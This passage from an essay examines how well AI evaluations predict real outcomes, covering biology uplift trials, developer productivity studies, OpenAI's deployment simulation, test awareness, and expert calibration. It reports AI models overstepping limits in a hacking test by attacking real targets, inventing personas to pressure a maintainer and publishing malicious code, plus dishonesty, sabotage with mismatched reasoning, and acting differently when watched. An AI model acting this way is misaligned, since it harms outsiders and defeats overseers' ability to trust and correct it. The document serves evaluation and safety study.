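The ranking of the groups is also uncertain. There were only seventeen virologists, and none of Parry and colleagues' comparisons between groups reached statistical significance. When they repeatedly resampled their data, the superforecasters came out lowest and the virologists highest in more than 75% of the samples. But there was only one trial, and people who are sceptical of everything would have done well on it. Showing that superforecasters are better at this than virologists would take several trials, including some in which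 AI helps a lot.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer before the results was 0.3%, the same as in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study, even though a model had since passed the virology test that the earlier forecasters expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two studies used different forecasters and question wording, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But it is a reason to be careful with statements like "if a model passes this test, I will be five times as worried", because once a model passes, people may decide that the test meant less than they had thought.

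That decision might be wise, or it might just be a way to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. In this case, the trial gave it some support. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested only work done on a computer and got a very different result. Novices tackled eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

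The two studies are compatible because they measured different things, and a novice who gets a correct answer from AI can still fail at the lab work. In Active Site's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows people what to do with their hands. The models also often gave wrong advice on the DNA task, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

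For biological weapons, the study is closer to a written test than to a laboratory trial, so the fourfold improvement isn't real-world evidence just because real people took part. For harms that need only a computer, such as hacking or fraud, a trial at a computer could be the right kind.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Forecasts went wrong in the same direction for software development, which people do at a computer. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. For nearly all of the tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's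 Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers measured the effect as

Change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. Economists predicted −39% and machine-learning experts −38%, after reading a detailed description of the trial. The developers themselves predicted −24%. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so the tasks took longer with AI. The economists had expected a task to take 0.61 times as long with AI, and it took 1.19 times as long, so they were off by a factor of about 2. The developers were off by a factor of 1.6.

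After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They had done the work themselves but never did the same task both with and without AI, so they had nothing to compare their impressions with. An evaluator who has spent weeks using a new model could misjudge its usefulness for the same reason.

The trial had only sixteen developers, who knew their projects unusually well and worked to unusually strict quality standards. They also reported their own working times. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, some of which are specific to this kind of work. They warn against concluding that AI doesn't help developers elsewhere, or that later models would slow these developers down.

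Later models probably didn't slow developers down. METR, which had run the first trial, started another in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it reported that AI now seemed to shorten tasks by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% shorter to 9% longer).

But METR considers these figures unreliable, and likely to understate the benefit. A growing number of developers didn't want to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

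The economists and machine-learning experts may therefore have been early rather than completely wrong. A forecast of −38% was badly off for spring 2025 but might be about right for some developers a year later. Anyone who concluded from the first trial alone that AI coding tools don't work would have made the opposite mistake.

### Whether trials understate what a model can do

A trial measures what particular people achieve with a model in a limited time, and other people might achieve more. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have examined it. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities. Four hours of training may not be enough, and a determined criminal might practise for months or use tools others have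 built on top of the model.

If poor use of AI were the whole explanation, the people who used it most should have done best. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this in the cell-growing task, but their estimate is imprecise. Heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. People who were struggling may also have asked the AI for more help, which would hide a real benefit.

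The models also kept improving during the trial. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The result therefore applies mostly to models from the first half of 2025, which are several generations old as of December 2026.

Other features of the trial could make AI-assisted novices look more capable than they would be outside it. The organisers supplied the laboratory and all the materials, split the work into separate tasks, simplified some of them and switched off safeguards. A real attacker would have to find equipment, avoid attention and put the steps together. Luca Righetti, a METR researcher and one of the trial's two senior authors, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

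All of this matters for judging how dangerous a model is, but most of it doesn't excuse the forecasters' errors. They were predicting what these novices would do in this laboratory in eight weeks, not what a skilled attacker might do in a year. If novices use AI badly, a good forecaster should expect that and give a lower estimate.

### Regular trials as a check on quicker tests

Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, which is too short for an eight-week trial. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Righetti proposes that companies keep using quick tests for each release, and that a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, be used to check whether the quick tests' results mean what evaluators think they mean.

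Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a quick test, and in a trial 8%, 12% and 20% of novices using them finish the laboratory work, compared with 7% of novices without AI. An evaluator could then use the test with some confidence for a new model that scores 70%. If the trial results were instead 8%, 7% and 9%, she would know that higher test scores are a poor guide to how well novices do in a laboratory. Either finding would remain useful after the three models were outdated, at least until people learned to use AI much better or a new model scored far above 80%.

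Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to create and another set of biology questions $2.9 million, and models now beat most such tests within months. He thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run a trial, since Active Site's took a team of four more than a year. Government institutes could run the trials, or AI companies could pay for them jointly. Righetti has a stake in the idea, but the costs he gives are small for these companies.

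Small sample size is a more serious problem. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial needs about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubles the rate. Active Site's trial had about 76 in each. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed once a trial has its participants and adding another model is then straightforward, but recruiting four times as many novices would still take a lot of work. To get more information from each participant, organisers could use easier tasks or measure how far each person gets, but they would then have to show that getting further predicts finishing.

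Trial results are also slow to arrive. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its paper came out the following February. Righetti accepts such delays only where a company can reverse its decision, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers. A company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, so learning of a danger six months later is too late.

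Novices are also the easiest people to study. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, by contrast, concerns AI that could replace the rare specialists able to develop new weapons. A trial of that ability would need teams of experts, a way to measure success at something nobody has done before, and much stricter security. Righetti thinks such trials are possible and that researchers should start small ones now. Until they do, evaluators have no comparable check on their judgments about expert attackers.

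### Why tests are getting harder to interpret

As models improve, the quick tests need checking more often and become less precise. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of METR's November 2026 update that the abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Once a model can do nearly all the tasks in a set, few are left to distinguish it from a better one. METR can add longer tasks, but it then has to pay skilled people to spend days on them or guess how long people would take. Cotra noted in March that METR's set had few very long tasks and that many of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses.

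Small decisions in the analysis can substantially change estimates of a model's time horizon. METR reported in March 2026 that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. ErnestScribbler calculated that including people's failed attempts at the tasks, which METR had left out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Evaluators can therefore be fairly confident about how fast models are improving on these tasks, but much less confident about how long a task any particular model can do.

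The November update adds tasks that require judgment and that no program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Software can check answers in coding and mathematics, so developers can train models heavily in those fields, and scores there may be a poor guide to performance on work that software can't check.

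Some evidence from real work supports this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents affect the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If that is right, METR's 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks may be roughly ten times the horizon on the work that OpenAI's researchers give their models.

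In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) gets much larger ratios by requiring 80% success instead of 50%. He calculates that horizons estimated from tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He derived the test figures by converting scores on a different index of ability, and he discusses the objection that some of the companies' real tasks were impossible. Skilled people might also fail some of those tasks, and without a human success rate on the same work, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the models.

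A METR study from the same month reported that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But Anthropic had METR remove much of the evidence before publication, so outsiders can't weigh this result against OpenAI's.

### How the evaluators themselves did

The forecasters in these studies were biologists, biosecurity researchers, economists, machine-learning experts and skilled generalists, and most of them didn't test AI models professionally. Their errors show that informed readers can easily misjudge what a test score means. People who run evaluations might do better, because they know how the tests work and where they fall short.

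The little evidence about evaluators is mixed. After consulting experts and running pilot tests, Active Site's team planned its trial on the assumption that 40.4% of novices with AI would finish. That was nearly eight times the actual rate and almost the same as the virologists' forecast. The team also greatly underestimated how many people would complete the cell-growing task without AI. However, planning assumptions aren't quite forecasts, because planners may assume a large effect to make an affordable trial look big enough.

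METR's staff seem to have become more cautious. When METR surveyed people in early 2026 about how much AI had changed the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was phrased. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects its staff had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. That would be a good example of learning from feedback, but nobody measured how much AI had actually helped the respondents, so the staff may have overcorrected.

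A repeat of the laboratory trial would be a fairer test of evaluators. Parry and colleagues' forecasters, who now know the 2025 result, expect 7% of novices with AI to finish in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in one with 2030 models. Before such a trial begins, a company's biology evaluators could record their own forecast, using what they learned from testing the new models. If their forecast is no more accurate than the 7%, they have learned little from their tests about what a novice can do with a model in a laboratory.

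## Checking behaviour tests against what deployed models do

A released model writes millions of real replies, so a company can check a behaviour test by counting how often the behaviour appears in ordinary use. This check needs no volunteers or laboratory and can produce an answer within weeks. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's models, using forecasts that anyone could score. Their results are fairly encouraging about common misbehaviour in chats, but much less helpful for AI agents that work alone for hours, which surprised their evaluators more than once in 2026.

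### Rehearsing a release with old conversations

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. The researchers search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the list, and add any they find.

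Next, the researchers have a separate AI model, the grader, read each reply and decide whether it shows a particular misbehaviour. The grader's instructions stay the same from then on. If it flags 30 replies in 100,000, the researchers forecast the same rate in real use. After the release, the same grader reads a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the rate it finds with the forecast.

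The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven of the 20 behaviours they tracked were kinds of forbidden content, such as hateful or extremist text. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. The results may not hold for business customers, conversations with attached files, people who didn't share their data, or users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, because the sample left them out.

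Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. For the earlier models, the team ran the simulation in retrospect. The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

A close match between forecast and outcome shows only that the simulation predicted the grader's verdicts. If the grader misses half of a model's lies in both the simulation and deployment, the forecast will look accurate even though users receive twice as many lies as the grader counted.

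### Which way a behaviour will move

A company deciding on a release first wants to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with a method that OpenAI already used for its system cards, which tests a model on difficult prompts taken from real conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

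Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremist content. No model gave a bad answer to those prompts, so the test indicated no change each time, while the real rate changed by factors of between 2.5 and 17.9. These misses are real, but they repeat a single failure. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right in nine and the difficult prompts in seven, a much smaller lead.

Nine of the 13 cases also come from the retrospective studies. In the four from GPT-5.4, the simulation was right in all four and the difficult prompts were right in two. Coin tosses would get all four right about one time in 16.

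### How often it will happen

Predicting a rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, which compares rates by their ratio.

A forecast can correlate well with observed rates of misbehaviour just by reflecting that some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of "no change" from GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study. The typical errors are also similar. The simulation's median error is a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, and that of "no change" is about 1.5 for GPT-5.4.

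The two methods made their errors in different places, as a few of the rates show (all are per 100,000 replies).

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
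| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted the first three changes very well. For the last three behaviours it forecast a large fall, and the rate rose.

Williams and colleagues had decided in advance to compare the methods with a logarithmic scoring rule. The simulation scored better than "no change" for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. A few common behaviours dominate that average. Without the fifth row (invented facts), the simulation would have had the better average, and without the first row it would have trailed by more than twice as much. Neither method therefore has a clear lead.

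An earlier version of the analysis put the simulation ahead, though not significantly, because it gave GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 268. The team found this mistake after seeing the outcomes, corrected it, and reported that the correction made its own method look worse.

The simulation was more accurate than a prediction of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows before a release which behaviours those will be. The company can see only which large changes the simulation predicts. For GPT-5.4, it predicted eight. Four of those behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in the predicted direction, one changed in that direction by slightly less, and three changed in the opposite direction. A large predicted change is therefore worth investigating, but evaluators can't yet be confident that it will happen.

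For GPT-5.4, nine forecasts were wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more, and all nine were too low, so the simulation made the model look better behaved than it turned out to be. One release isn't enough to tell whether the method always does this, but if the next few forecasts are also too low, OpenAI can correct for it.

### Where the errors came from

The largest error was for the calculator trick in the last row, which was 21 times as common as the simulation predicted. A prediction of no change would have been off by a factor of only about 3.

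To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation again using conversations between people and GPT-5.4 itself. This removed any error from changes in what users asked, so the remaining gap between simulated and real replies had to come from the set-up. The set-up caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched real use perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

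The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from what serves real users. They have since changed this. If they are right, the next set of forecasts should have no errors as large as 21.

Tools are harder to handle because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another AI model imitate the tools. The team tried this on coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, asking an AI judge to tell the real session from the simulated one. At first the judge chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the imitator more information, such as the original session and a matching copy of the code, that rose to 49.5%, so the judge did no better than chance. But a simulation that looks real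 to an AI judge may still give poor forecasts.

Users also change. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. Updates to ChatGPT explain some of this variation, but a forecast based on several months of old conversations may still describe a mix of uses that no longer exists. Williams and colleagues now think more recent conversations would have worked better.

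### Failures that happen once in ten million conversations

The simulation can miss rare failures because its sample may not contain any. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including a case, while a billion real conversations would include about a hundred. OpenAI puts the practical limit in these experiments at one case in 200,000 messages.

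Researchers could learn more about a model's rare reactions to things users already do by choosing riskier conversations and then correcting for that selection. This wouldn't help with failures that depend on a new ability, because nobody could have used that ability in the old conversations.

The search for unlisted misbehaviour has a similar limit. For GPT-5.4, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. It calculated that it would probably have found any new behaviour with a rate above about 3 in 100,000. This calculation assumes that the search never misses a behaviour that occurs ten or more times in the sample. The evidence for this is thin. The search would have caught the calculator trick before it first appeared in GPT-5.1, but that is one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it.

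### A weaker version for outsiders

People outside OpenAI can't see its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers held with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues ran the simulation on 100,000 of these, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The simulation on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

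Some forecasts miss by much more than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested five OpenAI models this way in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If an outsider forecasts 10 cases in 100,000, the real number could therefore plausibly be 1 or 100. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, because people in 2023 mostly used models to chat.

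Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which is sometimes the only evidence that a false statement was deliberate. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for dishonest behaviours only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

Sheahan and Carroll then had an OpenAI model judge replies by models from four companies. Its ranking of 11 of these models agreed on 53 of 55 pairs with the ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages elaborate situations to draw out dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which of two explanations is right. Ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model will act when much more is at stake. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up, in which case the agreement is little evidence about dangerous behaviour.

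### Tests that look like tests

Another advantage of real conversations over invented ones is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of transcripts came from a test or from real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

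This shows that a model can recognise tests when asked to. The researchers also checked how often GPT-5.2's reasoning mentions being tested when no one has asked about it. The reasoning mentioned being in a test of alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Newer models seem to do this more. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The institute also found that recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

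Both changes threaten the measurements themselves. If a grader relies on a model's reasoning to detect lies, it will count fewer lies once the model stops writing its reasoning down. The forecast and the outcome would both fall, so they could still match. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

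But a model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. Suppose one model lies in 4% of cases whether or not it recognises a test. Tests would measure that rate correctly even if the model recognised all of them. A second model lies in 4% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognises half of the tests, they will show a rate of 2%. If it recognises 90%, they will show 0.4%, a tenth of the real rate. The evaluator needs to know how much recognition changes behaviour, which the 96% doesn't measure.

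cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this complaint about the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found almost nothing in the card about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

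A model that suspects it is being tested can look either safer or more dangerous than it is. It will look safer if the suspicion makes it behave well, but it may look more dangerous if it thinks its victims are imaginary and does things it would never do to real people. Evaluators can find out which by rerunning the test with only the clues that suggest a test changed, as they did after the incident with Mythos 5.

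### What the early tests of Mythos Preview missed

Before letting Claude Mythos Preview work more widely as an agent internally, Anthropic ran a new 24-hour review of the model's alignment. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged in its April 2026 risk report that the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, while it was monitoring the model's work inside the company. Anthropic had been worried about long tasks on networked computers, which it found hard to test properly in a short time.

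A day of testing wasn't enough to find the model's worst behaviour. It is harder to say how badly the reviewers misjudged the model, because there is no forecast to compare with the outcome. They may have expected to miss things, since the company kept monitoring the model, which is how it caught the behaviour.

Anthropic had already seen this behaviour when it gave the model its "very low" risk rating. Three days after publishing the report, Anthropic narrowed some of its wording to clarify that certain passages concerned only risks from failures like those it had already seen in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. It also clarified that its red team had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. The company had relied on monitoring to catch what its tests missed, so the original description of the red team's work would have given readers too much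 confidence in that safeguard.

Some tests did find warning signs in Mythos Preview. UK AISI started models partway through a task in which the earlier steps already included reasoning about sabotage. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match its visible actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models. This kind of test can show how a model behaves once sabotage is under way, but not how often it would start sabotage on its own.

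### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a computer on which AI agents were taking a hacking test. The agents had to find a piece of protected data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten of them, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other was among the 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

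In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but said several cases had come close to causing it.

Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%. That interval is too narrow because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 separate actions the institute counted came from one sustained effort.

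The institute hadn't published a forecast, but its decisions show roughly what it expected. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and didn't anticipate that they would use it against real people. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. It also didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that a model with alignment training needed that instruction.

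UK AISI had already seen a milder case, which it described in another report. A model was taking a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a mistake in the set-up. It ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. The institute called it a "stand-out case". A similar mistake may have contributed to what happened in July, when the instructions in some runs wrongly led Mythos 5 to treat the task as having no legitimate solution. But the model also went outside the permitted limits in runs where it had everything it needed.

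### How Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic was also surprised by its own incidents in that period, in which Claude models reached the internet by mistake during hacking tests. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. On 30 July the company said that these incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it misidentified them as part of a simulation.

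In a longer assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's written reasoning. Its researchers had gone back to the Mythos 5 transcript, made it clearer that the target was real, and let the model continue from there. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

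Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company's first explanation, which it reached within days by trusting the least reliable source, had been too reassuring.

The institute reached a similar view of its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. In UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

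Mythos 5 often wrote that it was in a simulation, but that belief explains little of its behaviour. An evaluator would have been wrong to dismiss its bad behaviour as role-play. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That is very different from an operational failure, which was the explanation given in July, although for different incidents.

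### Whether the surprise was a fair test

Both organisations could reply that the conditions were very different from commercial use. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, given the agents internet access and told them to attack a target. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to act this way unless asked to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the filters on its public model, Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents of its own that it studied in depth.

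This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the July incident shows that ordinary users of Fable 5 were in danger, but it is weaker for Mythos 5. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers that model to invited organisations for defensive security work without the filters built into Fable 5. The institute says nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested, but some Mythos 5 users may be closer to those conditions than the phrase "unlike commercial use" suggests.

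The reply also doesn't excuse the evaluators' failure to foresee what the model would do. They chose the conditions and knew the filters were off, and behaviour should be easier to predict in one's own test than in the world.

Deployment simulation wouldn't have helped much either. In the main study, it generated a single reply to an ordinary chat, while the models in Anthropic's own incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours per run.

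A different reply is that none of this was really new. Mythos 5 was already known to be good at hacking, and Anthropic's earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same faults. For example, Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical in a business test, then reasoned its way into doing it, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Anthropic says the incidents were more severe than anything it had previously reported, but not a new kind of misalignment.

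The evaluators deserve credit for spotting the kind of failure. But nobody can predict from a model's ability to hack whether it will attack a stranger, or from its occasional recklessness how far it will go. Anthropic accepts this, writing that its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

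Warnings are also easy to find in hindsight. System cards describe many small faults, and most of them may never grow into anything worse. To know how much attention such a fault deserves, we would need to follow all of them and count how many became serious, and nobody has published that count. We also can't infer from these two surprises whether evaluators are usually too relaxed, because a model that does something shocking makes the news, while one that behaves better than its evaluators feared usually doesn't.

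The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and was resuming most of its work. Anthropic added tests based on its own incidents. In a re-creation of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

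The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Anthropic is cautious about its 30% because the newer models in its re-creation did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Evaluators can make a replica more convincing, but any replica that is safe to run gives the model a true reason to think that nobody will get hurt.

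## Testing evaluators on cases whose answers are known

An evaluator who predicts how a model will behave after release may wait months to find out whether she was right. Testing her on cases whose answers are already known is quicker. A colleague might secretly plant a fault in some of ten models and ask her for the probability that each one is faulty. He can then score her answers as soon as she submits them, using a rule such as the Brier score. This also avoids selective feedback, because she learns whether the models she rejected were actually faulty.

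For decades, risk analysts and forensic laboratories have tested experts on cases whose answers are known. AI companies and institutes started recently, and most of their exercises with human evaluators have involved only a few models.

### Cooke's method for weighting a panel

In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to combine experts' opinions by testing the experts first. They answer calibration questions, whose answers only the analysts know, as well as the questions the analysts care about. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) describes a typical case. The panel answered calibration questions about past changes in food prices and forecast future changes under different versions of Brexit. The experts who were most accurate and informative about the past received the most weight in the combined forecast.

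For each question, an expert usually gives a low value, with a 5% chance that the true answer is below it, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer in the lowest interval, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest. Cooke measures how far the expert's results are from this pattern:

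D = 2q × Σ s ln(s/p)

Here q is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in an interval, and p is the share that should have fallen there. The sum runs over the four intervals. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large. The best possible score is 1, and a score near 0 means bad luck is a poor explanation for the differences between s and p.

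An expert can do well on calibration with ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke adds a score for informativeness. It compares the expert with someone who spreads their belief evenly over all the plausible values:

Informativeness = Σ p ln(p/r)

where r is the share of the plausible values that an interval covers. The expert's score is the average over all the questions. As *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) explains, an expert's weight is proportional to the two scores multiplied together. Experts whose performance falls below a cut-off get no weight at all, and *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) notes that the user of the method sets the cut-off.

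Suppose three experts, Ingrid, Marco and Yusuf, answer 20 calibration questions about past AI tests. Each answers too high as often as too low.

| | Ingrid | Marco | Yusuf |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers outside the 90% range | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Calibration score | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.0001 |
| Share of plausible values the range covers | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| Informativeness score | 0.37 | 0.95 | 1.76 |
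| Calibration × informativeness | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.0002 |
| Weight | 38% | 62% | 0% |

Marco gets the most weight, although Ingrid's calibration is perfect, because his four misses in 20 could easily be bad luck and his ranges are half as wide as hers. Yusuf gets no weight, because half of the true answers fell outside his ranges, which should have contained 90% of them.

The analysts then ask for the chance that more than 10% of novices in a new laboratory trial will finish the work. Ingrid says 40%, Marco 20% and Yusuf 2%. The plain average is 21%, and the average using Cooke's weights is 28%.

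The calibration score depends only on which interval each true answer landed in, not on how far the answer was from the expert's middle value. Yusuf's middle values might have been the closest of the three on every question. In that case, keeping his estimates and widening his ranges would be better than dropping him.

### Whether the weights beat a plain average

Cooke and a colleague, Louis Goossens, compared the weights with a plain average in 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that the weighted panel scored higher in 44 of them. But Cooke and Goossens graded both by Cooke's own formula, on the same questions that had set the weights, so the comparison doesn't show how well the weighted panel would do on new questions.

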